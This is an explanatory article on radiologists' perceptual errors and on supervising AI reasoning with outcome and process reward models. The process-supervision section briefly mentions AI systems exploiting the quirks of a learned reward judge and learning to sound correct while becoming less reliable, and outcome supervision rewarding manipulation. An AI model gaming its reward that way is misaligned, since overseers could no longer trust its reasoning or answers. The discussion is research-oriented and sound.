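# Expert Perceptual Errors and the Supervision of AI Reasoning

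## How experts read images, and how an AI's reasoning is supervised

Expert perceptual errors are failures by trained observers to notice or correctly judge something visible. Much of the evidence comes from radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and scans, partly because hospitals keep the images and others can re-examine them years later. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, puts the everyday error rate at 3–5% of the studies that radiologists report. Perceptual errors, in which the radiologist misses an abnormality present in the image, make up 60–80% of errors.

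Such experts now also supply material for training AI. Developers train some models to reproduce what experts did, and train or check others by judging each step of their reasoning against a standard that people set. Whether models also learn the experts' characteristic misses is a question that involves both the psychology of image reading and the supervision of AI reasoning.

### From first glance to decision

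A radiologist forms an impression of a chest X-ray before moving their eyes. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) describes an experiment in which Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine showed radiologists chest films for 200 milliseconds, about the length of a single glance. The radiologists classified about 70% of the films correctly, and were nearly perfect when they had unlimited time.

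This ability is learned. Bilalić, Grottenthaler and colleagues (2022), in *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance*, gave the same kind of test to 16 radiologists and 18 final-year medical students. The students did no better than chance. The radiologists did far better, but they lost much of their advantage when the films were upside down, and an extra 300 milliseconds helped them only with upright films. In another experiment, the researchers marked in advance where a nodule (a small rounded growth in the lung) might appear. The students then beat chance too, and the radiologists' lead shrank. Much of their expertise seems to lie in knowing how a whole chest should look.

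Researchers once described image reading as search, then recognition, then decision. Taylor (2017), in *Perceptual errors in pediatric radiology*, explains that later work revised this into a sequence in which readers first form an overall impression, which picks out the most conspicuous abnormalities and directs their eyes, then do a focused search, and then decide. But Sheridan and Reingold (2017), in *The Holistic Processing Account of Visual Expertise in Medical Image Perception*, discuss an experiment in which a brief preview of the image did not improve radiologists' later search. Bilalić and colleagues suspect the method was responsible, because the readers had to search through a small moving window and could not use what they had glimpsed.

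Radiologists can also sense that an image is abnormal without being able to say where. After seeing a mammogram (a breast X-ray) for a fraction of a second, they can tell abnormal from normal better than chance, but when asked to mark the suspicious place they do no better than guessing. More time does not obviously sharpen this first impression. Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021), in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk*, compared radiologists who had half a second to form one with others who had unlimited time, and found no consistent difference. A radiologist may therefore know that something is wrong without being able to explain why, which matters if someone later asks for the reasons in writing.

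Experts also search selectively, because they learn where abnormalities do not occur and stop looking there. In one study of lung CT, a scan made up of many slices, Wu and Wolfe report that radiologists searched only 26% of the lung tissue on average, and that this region contained 75% of the nodules. This is efficient, but it leaves a quarter of the nodules outside the area searched. Better readers do not always look at less of the image. Alexander, Waite and colleagues (2026), in *Microsaccade Dynamics Enhance Nodule Detection and Discriminate Reader Expertise Levels*, tracked 26 people, from complete novices to senior radiologists, over 148 chest X-rays, and the most accurate readers covered more of the image than the rest. The task probably explains some of this. Every X-ray contained exactly one nodule and the readers knew it, so it helped to keep searching, whereas the least accurate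 group tended to give up and guess after about eight seconds.

### Search, recognition and decision errors

In 1978 Kundel, Nodine and Dennis Carmody used eye tracking to sort missed lung nodules by whether and how long the reader had looked at them. Their three categories are still standard, and a chest X-ray with a single nodule can illustrate all three.

In a search error, the reader never looks at the finding. For example, a nodule sits high in the lung, where the collarbone crosses it, and the reader looks only at the heart and lower lungs. In a recognition error, the reader looks at the nodule, which may overlap a rib, but moves on after a third of a second without recognizing it. In a decision error, the reader looks at the nodule several times but mistakes it for a blood vessel seen end-on and leaves it out of the report. In the original study, about 30% of misses were search errors,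 25% were recognition errors and 45% were decision errors, so in most cases the reader had looked at the nodule.

Researchers distinguish recognition errors from decision errors by how long the reader looked near the nodule. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019) gives the original cut-off as 600 milliseconds; other researchers have used a full second, and Taylor gives 0.48 seconds. Brunyé and colleagues point out that a long look need not mean the reader recognised anything, because people also stare at what they cannot make out. The proportions of each type of error also change with the technology. Wu and Wolfe see signs that search errors make up a larger share in CT, which produces far more images per patient and puts readers under pressure to move quickly.

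Hospital audits cannot make these distinctions. An auditor has only the image and the report, so if the report does not mention a nodule, the auditor cannot tell whether the radiologist overlooked it or studied it for three seconds and dismissed it. Some of the errors that audits count as failures of perception are probably decision errors in the eye-tracking sense. Two further patterns can involve more than one of the three types of error. In satisfaction of search, a reader who has found one abnormality becomes more likely to miss another. In inattentional blindness, a reader busy with one task fails to notice an unexpected object in plain view.

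### Sensitivity and threshold

A count of misses does not show how well someone sees, because a reader can avoid misses by calling every image abnormal. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such judgements, therefore uses two rates. The hit rate is the share of abnormal images that the reader calls abnormal, and the false alarm rate is the share of normal images that the reader calls abnormal.

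| | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold (C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 1.68 | 0.00 |
| Reader B | 60 of 100 | 8 of 100 | 1.66 | 0.58 |

Sensitivity, written d′, is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. For Reader A that is 0.84 − (−0.84). Threshold, written C, is minus half the sum of the same two z-values, and a higher number means that the reader demands more evidence before reporting. Reader B misses twice as many nodules as Reader A, but tells nodules from normal tissue almost exactly as well. The difference is caution. Had Reader B raised 20 false alarms as well, d′ would have dropped to about 1.1, and the extra misses would reflect poorer discrimination. (Doctors often use "sensitivity" for the hit rate alone. Here it always means d′.)

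Raat and colleagues note that radiologists reached a d′ of 1.0 on this scale after viewing a chest film for 200 milliseconds, and 2.5 with free viewing. Readers differ in both discrimination and threshold. *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound* compares six examiners and describes two who discriminated less well than the best of the group and were also more inclined to call a growth malignant. Instructions or incentives can fairly easily shift a reader's threshold to reduce misses, but this produces more false alarms. Better discrimination also reduces misses, but it usually requires training or better images.

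### One problem, supervised four ways

Large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, commonly write out the steps of their reasoning before they answer. These steps are called a reasoning trace, and the term also covers a person's recorded steps. Developers can use traces in several ways, and a school word problem shows the differences. A man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. How many masks does he use in two days?

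In imitation training, people write out solutions (3 × 2 = 6 masks a day, 6 × 2 = 12 masks in two days) and the model learns to produce text like theirs. The method is also used outside arithmetic. *Seeing through experts' eyes* describes GazeX, a model trained on radiologists' eye movements and reasoning as they read chest X-rays.

Outcome supervision scores only the final answer and ignores the steps. In the mask problem, which comes from *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), only an answer of 12 earns credit. One of the paper's models answered 12, so it earns full credit under outcome supervision, even though it wrote that the man "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that there are "2 days in a day".

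Under process supervision, someone judges each step. They accept the opening calculation of six masks a day but reject the sentence about two days in a day, even though the final total is correct.

People cannot read every step a model writes, so developers train a second model, a process reward model, to predict human judgements. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision (2024)* defines two kinds of reward model. An outcome reward model takes a question q and a whole response x and returns the probability that the final answer is right. A process reward model returns a probability for each step, p_t = PRM([q, x_1 … x_(t−1)], x_t), given the question and everything written before that step. Multiplying the step probabilities gives a score for the whole solution. If the garbled mask solution scores 0.95 on its first step and 0.10 on its second, its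 overall score is about 0.10. A clean solution with 0.95 on both steps scores about 0.90, so the system picks it.

### Two founding experiments

Uesato and colleagues, at the AI company DeepMind, ran the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of supervision on a language task. Using GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, they measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a correctly answered problem had at least one wrong step in its trace. A model trained only on whether its answers were right got 23.5% of them wrong, close to the 22.3% for a model trained to imitate human solutions. But among the correct answers, 19.8% of the first model's traces contained a mistake, compared with 11.4% of the second's. Adding a reward model to choose among many attempts reduced these trace error rates to 12.4% and 4.4% respectively.

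These trace figures are uncertain because human raters disagreed about what counts as a mistake. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if both raters had to object and 31.7% if one objection were enough. Surprisingly, the predictions of a reward model trained only on final answers matched human judgements of the steps more often (85%) than they matched the answer-based labels used to train it (77%). Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps seldom lead to good answers.

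The following year Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found that process supervision had a clear advantage in final answers as well. They worked at OpenAI with models built on GPT-4 and used MATH, a much harder set of problems. They also collected far more human feedback, and released about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions as PRM800K. For each test problem, a model wrote many solutions and a reward model chose one. The process reward model chose correctly on 78.2% of 500 test problems, more than an outcome reward model or a majority vote. On recent science and mathematics exams, which the models could not have seen in training, process supervision scored 72.9%, outcome supervision 63.8% and majority vote 61.3%.

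The large models had been trained on different data, which made that comparison harder to interpret, so Lightman and colleagues repeated it with small models trained on identical solutions, using their large process reward model in place of human labellers. Process supervision again performed better. They attribute the earlier near-tie to scale, because a little process supervision performs about as well as a lot of outcome supervision but does better as the number of labels grows.

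Lightman and colleagues also argued that process supervision is safer, which accounts for much of its appeal. Outcome supervision rewards whatever reaches the right result, including bad reasoning and, in domains less tidy than arithmetic, manipulation or luck. Process supervision rewards reasoning that people can read and endorse. In mathematics, it also performed better, so developers had no reason to avoid it. Lightman and colleagues said nobody knew how far this result would hold beyond mathematics. Uesato and colleagues noted another limit, which is that the written steps need not match the computation inside the model. Step-level supervision can therefore catch a right answer reached by bad reasoning only when the bad reasoning appears in those steps.

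### Step-level supervision in 2025 and 2026

Process reward models now have several uses. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Brbic, 2026) tests them on finding the first wrong step in a solution, choosing among candidate answers and providing the reward during training. *Recycling Failures* (2026) uses them to locate the faulty steps in failed attempts so that those attempts can be used in training. The review *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that the technique has also spread to models that reason about images and to agents, which carry out tasks over many actions.

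The biggest change since 2023 is in who supplies the labels. Expert annotation of every step is expensive, so developers have looked for substitutes. A common one is to stop a solution after a given step, let a model finish it many times, and score the step by the fraction of completions that reach the known answer. This costs less, but it loses some of the benefit of process supervision. Nearly every continuation of the garbled mask solution would end at 12, so the step with "2 days in a day" would score well. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes (2026)* has another AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, mark each step as valid or not, given the correct answer. *LeanPRM (2026)* takes its labels from Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof line by line, and Brbic uses neither human labels nor answer keys.

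A process reward model is a learned judge, wherever its labels come from. *VeriGate (2026)* cautions that such models can carry bias from imperfect supervision, and that a system trained against them may learn to exploit their quirks. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning (2026)* warns that if the judge rewards steps that look plausible, the system being trained may "learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable".

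### When the standard has gaps

Mathematical work can be checked without relying on anyone's eyesight, for example with an answer key or a proof checker. Radiology has fewer such checks. Tissue from surgery or an autopsy sometimes settles what an image showed, but Brady notes that this is not usually how radiologists' errors are judged. One commonly accepted definition of error is a substantial departure from the consensus of one's peers. Under that definition, a mistake that most experts make on the same case does not count as an error. Outcome supervision does not solve this problem if the "correct" outcome is itself an expert's report.

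Quality control can have the same weakness. Lightman and colleagues admitted only labellers who agreed with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on a screening test. This is a sensible way to remove careless labellers, but it cannot reveal mistakes that the researchers and labellers share. Omissions are even harder to detect, because someone grading individual steps grades only what was written down. If a radiologist never looked at the top of the lung and so wrote nothing about it, there is no step to mark as wrong.

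The radiologists whose eye movements were used in GazeX spent most of their time on the lungs and heart and less on the edges of the image. This is reasonable practice, but it means they regularly give some areas little attention. If the expert steps used as the standard have systematic gaps like this, a model trained on them might acquire the same gaps, or it might avoid them because it processes the whole image differently. A reviewer who checks the model's steps, whether a person or another AI system, might notice what is missing, or might have the same habit and miss it too.

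## Experiments on missed second findings

Writers on radiology described satisfaction of search in the 1960s, decades before anyone tested it in a laboratory. Two of them, W. J. Tuddenham and M. J. Smith, thought that readers stop looking at a film once the first abnormality seems to explain what is wrong with the patient. The name comes from this explanation. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), in *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, review the research since then and report that the effect may account for up to a third of errors in some kinds of radiological reading. Psychologists who doubt the original explanation prefer the neutral term "subsequent search misses".

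Researchers cannot tell from hospital records whether one finding caused a radiologist to miss another. Suppose a radiologist reports a large tumour and overlooks a small rib fracture. The tumour may have distracted the radiologist, or the fracture may have been so faint that most readers would have missed it even on an otherwise normal film. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need to know how often readers find the same fracture when the tumour is absent.

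### The same abnormality, alone and with a companion

*Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology* (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 1990) introduced the design that most later experiments copy. The researchers took X-rays that contained a real ("native") abnormality and made a second version of each by adding a simulated nodule. The nodule never overlapped the native abnormality, which was identical in both versions. The researchers scored only what readers said about the native abnormality. If readers did worse when the nodule was present, only the nodule could have caused the difference.

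The researchers measured accuracy with receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves, which plot a reader's hit rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold. The area under the curve measures sensitivity regardless of the threshold the reader uses, with 0.5 meaning guessing and 1.0 meaning perfect accuracy. Readers' average area fell when the nodule was present, a drop that chance would not easily explain (p = 0.025). The evidence for a drop was weaker when the researchers pooled all the responses into a single curve (p = 0.080).

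Finding one abnormality can make readers more likely to miss another, even in a different image. *Missed fractures resulting from satisfaction of search effect* (Berbaum, El-Khoury and colleagues, 1994) tested this with 65 simulated trauma patients, each a series of X-rays that came from several real people but looked as if they belonged to one. In 46 of these cases, one X-ray showed a subtle fracture. The researchers then replaced one of the normal X-rays in the series with one showing another fracture. Readers who reported this added fracture were less accurate in detecting the subtle one.

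*Satisfaction of search for subtle skeletal fractures* (2012) describes an experiment in which 24 readers examined 70 simulated patients, some with injuries that threatened life or limb. It concludes that detecting such an injury may not make readers more likely to miss other findings. This fits poorly with the original explanation, since a serious injury should satisfy a reader's search for meaning at least as well as a minor one.

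### From lost accuracy to a stricter threshold

The early experiments used film. When researchers repeated the chest experiment with digital images, readers still reported fewer native abnormalities when a nodule was present, but for a different reason. In *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*, Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2015) had 20 radiologists read 64 digital chest X-rays twice, with and without an added nodule. The nodule did not significantly change how well they told abnormal from normal (p = 0.93), but it made them more reluctant to report anything else (p < 0.001).

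Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues (2017), in *The Impact of Fatigue on Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography*, found the same in 20 radiologists at or near the end of a working day. With the nodule present, the midpoint of their hit rates fell from 0.39 to 0.33, and the midpoint of their false alarm rates fell from 0.10 to 0.05. Calculated from these midpoints, sensitivity (d′) rises from about 1.0 without the nodule to 1.2 with it, and the threshold (C) rises from 0.78 to 1.04. Midpoints are a crude summary, so the small rise in d′ means little, but the nodule clearly made the radiologists more cautious.

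Berbaum and his co-workers also reanalysed the film studies with newer methods and found that the film readers, like the digital readers, had a stricter threshold. Only the film readers also lost accuracy. Berbaum and colleagues suggest that changes in training and practice may explain the difference, but say that the reason is unclear.

The same pattern appears in CT. In *Satisfaction of Search from Detection of Pulmonary Nodules in Computed Tomography* (2013), Caldwell, Ellingson and colleagues added simulated nodules to chest scans and tested two groups of trainee radiologists, 18 in one experiment and 14 in another. When the nodules were present, the trainees missed more of the other abnormalities but also raised fewer false alarms, and the area under their ROC curves did not change.

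A fracture can go unreported because the radiologist failed to see it or because they saw it and decided not to report it. The effect on the patient is the same, but the two errors have to be prevented in different ways, so researchers have put much of their effort into finding the cause.

### Do readers stop too early?

If the original explanation is right, a reader who has found an abnormality should finish sooner. In *Time Course of Satisfaction of Search*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1991) timed ten readers and found that total inspection time was the same whether the image contained two abnormalities, one or none. In a typical inspection of 46 seconds, readers found the added nodule at 18 seconds and the native abnormality at 25 seconds. They took no longer to find the native abnormality when the nodule was present than when it was absent.

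The timings also suggest a reason to stop searching eventually. False positives came at 33 seconds on average, later than the genuine finds, so a reader who keeps searching may increasingly report things that are not there.

Eye tracking seemed to rule out early stopping as the reason radiologists miss second findings on chest X-rays. In *Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1998) recorded where 20 radiologists looked on ten films. When the radiologists missed a native abnormality, they had gazed at the area around it for 7.80 seconds if a nodule was present and 7.45 seconds if it was not. So they had not stopped searching before reaching it, and by the usual gaze-time cut-offs these misses would count as decision errors.

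However, a radiologist may look at an abnormality for a long time without recognizing it. Adamo and colleagues describe another experiment from Berbaum's group in which radiologists talked through their search aloud. Judging by their comments, fewer of the misses were conscious dismissals than their gaze times implied. Talking aloud also reduced the effect, perhaps because it made them search more deliberately.

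Evidence from the abdomen suggested the opposite. Doctors sometimes give patients a contrast material that makes the bowel stand out on an X-ray, and radiologists reading these images tend to miss abnormalities outside the bowel that they would report on a plain film. Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1996), in *Cause of satisfaction of search effects in contrast studies of the abdomen*, tracked the gaze of ten radiologists and found that they spent significantly less time on the regions without contrast, and that most of the misses were search errors.

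By 2016, many researchers nonetheless no longer thought early stopping was the general cause of missed second findings. Wolfe wrote in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) that Berbaum's work had shown the idea to be incorrect, though he allowed that early stopping contributed to some misses.

But total inspection time is a poor test of the idea, because a reader who finds a nodule has to spend time examining it that would otherwise go to the rest of the image. Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, point out that the trainees in the CT experiment spent about 9 seconds longer on the slices that contained the added nodule and about 12 seconds less on the remaining slices. The total hardly changed, even though the rest of the lung received less attention.

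A 1995 experiment found that readers spent less time inspecting chest X-rays with two abnormalities, but the result is hard to interpret. Readers had at most 30 seconds per film and, as Adamo and colleagues note, ran out of time on more than 80% of trials. They had also looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed.

### A search tuned to the first target, or a mind too busy for the second

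If readers do not stop searching after finding one abnormality, the first find must change how they search for or judge the next. One proposal is that it narrows the attentional set, so someone who has just found a nodule starts looking for more nodules and becomes less likely to notice a fracture.

The best evidence that finding one target tunes people to look for similar ones comes from simulated airport baggage screening. Adamo and colleagues describe an experiment with nearly 100 kinds of target, in which people missed fewer second targets when these resembled the first in colour or category, and fewest when the two were identical, such as two pistols. But tuning cannot fully explain the misses, because people still missed some second targets that were identical to the first.

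Experts may be less prone than novices to missing a second finding. In *Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers*, Adamo, Roque and colleagues (2023) tested 34 people with experience of reading breast images and 42 students on computer-generated mammograms. Each image contained up to two lesions, which could be masses or calcifications (small calcium deposits). Both groups missed many second lesions. Overall, they found 52.2% of lesions that appeared alone and 29.6% of matching lesions when they had already found another.

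The students found 36.7% of second lesions of the same type as the first, but only 18.9% of those of the other type. The experienced readers found 29.4% and 29.8%, respectively. They know that masses and calcifications can occur together, so they may switch more readily from looking for one to looking for the other. They still found second lesions of the same type faster (3.9 seconds after the first, compared with 5.7 seconds for the other type), which suggests that the first lesion still influenced where they looked.

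However, these images were a poor test of expertise. All the masses were identical, as were all the calcifications, and the experienced readers found no more lesions overall than students who had never seen a mammogram. The result shows that medical experience does not protect people from missing second findings in an unfamiliar task, but it is weaker evidence of how radiologists perform at work.

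The other proposal is that the first find takes up some of the reader's attention and working memory, because the reader has to hold it in mind and make sense of it. Adamo and colleagues cite several experiments in support. People found more second targets when the first disappeared from the screen after they had marked it, presumably because they no longer had to keep track of it. They were also more likely to miss a target if their eyes reached it between 200 and 500 milliseconds after they had looked at the first, an interval in which people often fail to register a second item. Clutter around a target made it harder to find when it was the second target, but not when it was the only one.

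*The Role of Working Memory in Dual-Target Visual Search* (Gorbunova, Kozlov and colleagues, 2019) tested the idea more directly by giving people something extra to remember while they searched. If second misses came from a shortage of working memory, the extra load should have caused more of them, but in three experiments it did not. In some conditions, the search disrupted the memory task instead. These results weaken the broad claim about depleted resources, although a shortage of attention could still explain second misses.

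Adamo and colleagues try to combine the explanations. They propose that the searcher holds the first target in working memory as a template. The template directs attention towards similar objects and takes up capacity, then fades, so people who search for longer are more likely to notice something different. They acknowledge that the theory is largely untested. It would explain the link between short searches and second misses without assuming that searchers are "satisfied", so it is difficult to distinguish from early stopping unless researchers control search time.

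### Hidden faces and the time spent looking for them

Hollingworth and colleagues wanted to measure search time properly, using a task that ordinary people could do but that resembled radiology more than searching a screen of letters does. They hid semi-transparent faces in photographs of dense forest and jungle and asked people to find the "ghosts". An algorithm placed some faces where they stood out from the background and others where they blended into it. Each scene came in three versions, with a conspicuous face, a faint face or both, and each participant saw only one version. Each faint face was therefore identical whether it appeared alone or with a conspicuous one.

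Participants clicked on a face, rated their confidence, said whether it looked happy or angry, and went back to searching until they decided to end the trial. This let the researchers exclude the time spent answering questions from the search time. They tested 60 lay observers online, who had 30 minutes to complete 60 scenes, and 18 radiologists at a congress in Vienna, who had 15 minutes to complete 30 scenes.

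| | 60 lay observers | 18 radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous faces found, alone | 95.0% | 96.3% |
| Conspicuous faces found, with a faint companion | 95.0% | 94.4% |
| Faint faces found, alone | 58.3% | 68.5% |
| Faint faces found, with a conspicuous companion | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Time before giving up, having found nothing | 16.5 s | 31.9 s |
| Time before giving up, having found only the conspicuous face | 12.8 s | 21.2 s |

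Both times in the table come from trials on which people missed the faint face. Lay observers gave up nearly four seconds sooner when they had already found a conspicuous one. The radiologists' times include time spent answering the questions, which a programming error prevented the researchers from subtracting. Hollingworth and colleagues estimate that the radiologists' actual search time after a find was about 17.5 seconds, which would make the difference larger.

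Individual differences are consistent with the same conclusion. The researchers measured how long each lay observer kept searching after finding a conspicuous face that was the only one in the scene, which ranged from 2.4 to 21.2 seconds. People who searched for longer found more of the faint faces in two-face scenes (r = 0.54). They also had a smaller satisfaction of search effect, meaning a smaller gap between how many faint faces they found when the face was alone and when it appeared with another (r = −0.32). The second correlation is more relevant to the cause, but it is modest. Differences in search time account for about a tenth of the variation in the size of the effect. The researchers also didn't make anyone search for longer, so some other trait could explain both the longer searches and the smaller effect. Adamo and colleagues report that a similar correlation in an earlier experiment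 held after researchers controlled for people's ability to sustain attention, which makes general carelessness a less likely explanation.

The radiologists also showed the effect, even though they took longer over each scene than the lay observers and found more faces overall. Their drop was larger, at 18.5 percentage points against 10.2, but that comparison deserves little weight. The researchers had calculated that they needed about 40 people to detect the effect reliably, and they recruited only 18 radiologists, nine of whom said they were still in training. The radiologists also used nearly all of the 30 seconds they had per scene, so they may have felt more pressure to move on. Lay observers averaged 18.6 seconds, so a shortage of time is unlikely to explain their misses.

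Stopping early was also fairly sensible in this task. Each lay observer saw 36 scenes with a conspicuous face, 12 of which also contained a faint one, and 24 scenes without a conspicuous face, 12 of which contained a faint one. A faint face was therefore less likely in scenes with a conspicuous face (one in three) than in scenes without one (one in two). Participants did not know these proportions but may have picked up some sense of them, and Hollingworth and colleagues list the scarcity of two-face scenes among the possible reasons for early stopping.

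Wolfe makes a related point about foraging. A person picking blueberries should move to the next bush once the current one yields less than the average for the field, even though some berries remain. The same habit could be dangerous in a clinic, where a missed finding may be a cancer. One finding may also make another more likely. For example, a patient with one fracture after a car crash may well be more likely to have a second.

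### Correcting for the easy finds

The figures of 58.3% and 48.1% cover all the faint faces in each kind of scene. But theories of satisfaction of search concern what happens after someone has found the first target, so psychologists usually count only trials on which people found the conspicuous target first. In *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*, Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020) showed that this restriction can produce an apparent effect when there is none.

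Suppose people find target A 65% of the time when it is alone and target B 90% of the time, and suppose that finding one doesn't affect whether they find the other. In 1,000 scenes with both targets, they will find both in 585 and only B in 315. Suppose also that when they find both, they find B first 80% of the time, or in 468 scenes. The usual measure is how often people found A after finding B, which is 468 out of 468 + 315, or just under 60%. This is about five points below the 65% for A alone, even though finding B had no effect on finding A. The gap appears because the calculation leaves out the 117 scenes in which people found A first. A was easy to find in those scenes, and the single-target figure still includes scenes like them.

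Becker and colleagues correct for this by working out what the usual calculation should give if there were no real effect. Let p be the share of faint targets that people find when they are alone, and q the share of double finds in which the conspicuous target came first. Then:

expected rate = (p × q) / (p × q + 1 − p)

The numerator is the share of faint targets that people would find second, and the denominator adds the share they would miss. The rate at which people find the conspicuous target cancels out because the calculation includes only scenes in which they found it.

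For the lay observers in the forest experiment, p is 0.583. In two-face scenes, they found the conspicuous face and then the faint one 41.1% of the time, and the faint face and then the conspicuous one 5.6% of the time, so q is 41.1 / 46.7, or 0.88. Multiplying p by q gives 0.513, and 0.513 / (0.513 + 0.417) is about 0.55. Hollingworth and colleagues report an expected rate of 55.4% and an observed rate of 46.2%. The correction reduces the loss from 12.1 points (58.3 minus 46.2) to 9.2, so about a quarter of the apparent effect came from the counting method. The remaining loss is still larger than chance would readily produce (p-value = 0.003). For the radiologists, the expected rate was 66.3% and the observed rate 47.4%.

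The correction probably understates any satisfaction of search effect. It estimates q from the two-target scenes, where a real effect would reduce the number of faint targets that people find second. This would lower q, and therefore the expected rate, making the remaining gap too small. Becker and colleagues also offer a version that avoids this problem by estimating q from how quickly people find each target when it is alone.

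In two experiments of their own, they had 59 people look for the letters T and O among similar shapes. The usual calculation gave a significant effect, but both versions of the correction removed it. In a published data set with a stronger effect, the correction only reduced it. They also found that matching the single and double displays, as Adamo and colleagues did with their mammograms, does not fully solve the problem if researchers still count only second finds. The 22.6-point drop in the mammogram experiment is therefore probably an overestimate. Many of the earlier letter-search experiments behind the rival explanations used the uncorrected calculation, and the smaller effects among them may not be real.

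### Which cause, and which remedy

Early stopping now has the best support as a substantial cause of missed second findings, largely because researchers have begun to measure how long people keep searching after a first find. The forest experiment links that time to the misses, and in the CT and abdominal studies, radiologists gave less attention to the places where the other abnormalities lay. But the forest experiment used faces, and nobody has yet repeated it with radiologists reading medical images under the same controls. It also counted hits without constructing ROC curves, so we cannot tell from it how much a stricter threshold contributed to the misses. A stricter threshold may have contributed, since people clicked on empty places slightly less often in two-face scenes (3.2% of trials) than in single-face scenes (4.6%).

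For chest X-rays, early stopping fits the evidence less well. Radiologists spent more than seven seconds looking at abnormalities they missed, and in a 2015 study they became more reluctant to report abnormalities but did not spend less time on the image. A search tuned to the first target is still a plausible additional cause, especially in novices. The experiments on working memory weakened the support for the claim about depleted resources. Hollingworth and colleagues expect that several causes operate together.

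The right remedy depends on which of these explains the miss. A reader who stops too early needs a reason to continue, such as a rule that the search goes on after the first find. That would do little for a reader who looked at the second abnormality and decided not to mention it. This reader needs a lower threshold for reporting, which would also produce more false alarms. If the first find has biased the search toward similar abnormalities, naming other kinds to look for would help. If the first find is occupying the reader's attention, recording it and then hiding it from view might help.

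Helping readers with the first finding does not seem to stop them from missing others. In *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search*, Berbaum and Caldwell gave readers computer prompts that marked the added nodule and were never wrong. Readers still missed other abnormalities when the nodule was present, and their threshold for reporting may even have become stricter. In *The Influence of a Vocalized Checklist on Detection of Multiple Abnormalities*, Berbaum and Krupinski found that a spoken checklist did not remove the reluctance to report either.

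The cause of a miss also determines whether a record of the expert's work can reveal it. If a radiologist looks at a second abnormality for seven seconds but doesn't report it, the eye-tracking data include the long gaze, so developers who train a model on gaze and reports could in principle detect the omission by comparing the two. If the radiologist stops searching before looking at the abnormality, the comparison would not reveal the miss, and someone would have to examine the image again.

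## Experiments on unexpected findings

The readers who missed second findings were at least looking for abnormalities. In inattentional blindness, people busy with one task miss large, clearly visible things they had no reason to look for.

In *Gorillas in our midst* (1999), Simons and Chabris gave the best-known demonstration that people can miss unexpected events. They showed 192 people a 75-second video in which two teams, one in white shirts and one in black, each passed a basketball around, and asked them to count one team's passes. About 45 seconds in, a woman walked through the game for five seconds, either carrying an open umbrella or wearing a gorilla suit. Forty-six percent of the viewers did not report her, even when the researchers asked about her directly.

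What viewers noticed depended partly on which team they were watching. The gorilla suit was black, and 58% of people counting the black team's passes noticed it, compared with 27% of those counting the white team's. The woman with the umbrella wore pale colours that matched neither team, and the choice of team made little difference to how many people noticed her. The likely explanation is attentional set, which is what an observer is prepared to notice, through instruction or habit. People following black shirts may be ready to notice other black things, or people ignoring black shirts may ignore other black things too, but Simons and Chabris could not tell which. Looking in the right place was not enough, since many people missed the gorilla even though it crossed the paths of the players and balls they were following.

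Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, suggest that a radiologist searching an X-ray for something that would appear light might notice an unexpected light patch more readily than a dark one.

### A gorilla in the lung

Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The invisible gorilla strikes again*, tested whether trained observers are also prone to inattentional blindness. They asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of chest CT images for lung nodules. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla in the last set. It was 48 times the size of an average nodule, and 20 of the 24 radiologists did not report it. According to Hults and colleagues, eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked directly at it.

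By the usual classification, most of these misses look closest to recognition errors. They were not search errors, and they were probably not decision errors either, since it is hard to imagine a radiologist recognising a gorilla and deciding not to report it.

All 25 people without medical training who did the same task missed the gorilla. Only four people in the two groups combined noticed it, which is too few to tell whether expertise helps a little. A larger online study by Hults and colleagues found no clear benefit from experience. In it, 699 anaesthesiologists and trainees worked through simulated surgical cases, one of which included a chest X-ray with a gorilla's head in the shadow of the heart. Only 34 of them (4.9%) reported the gorilla, and the trainees did so slightly more often than the qualified doctors.

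Radiologists have no reason to look for a gorilla in a patient's lung, however. They might be more likely to notice an unexpected object that they have spent years learning to recognise and that could kill the patient if missed.

### A breast cancer in a search for nodules

In *The invisible breast cancer*, Williams, Carrigan and colleagues (2021) tested this with real abnormalities. In their first study, 50 radiologists, about half of them still in training, read a practice scan and then six chest CT scans. The researchers told them to click on every lung nodule of 3 mm or more and did not mention any other abnormality. The last scan contained 11 nodules, as well as enlarged lymph nodes and a breast mass 9.1 cm across. The mass was visible on 17 of the scan's 66 slices, and the researchers chose the case because both extra findings were clear at the display settings used for lungs.

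After the last scan, the radiologists answered four yes-or-no questions, starting with whether the case had seemed different and ending with whether it showed signs of breast cancer or enlarged lymph nodes. Thirty-three of the 50 (66%) did not report the breast cancer, and 15 (30%) did not report the lymph nodes. The true number who missed the cancer may be slightly higher. Two of the 17 who said they had seen signs of it had just denied noticing any other medically relevant finding, so the question may have prompted their answer.

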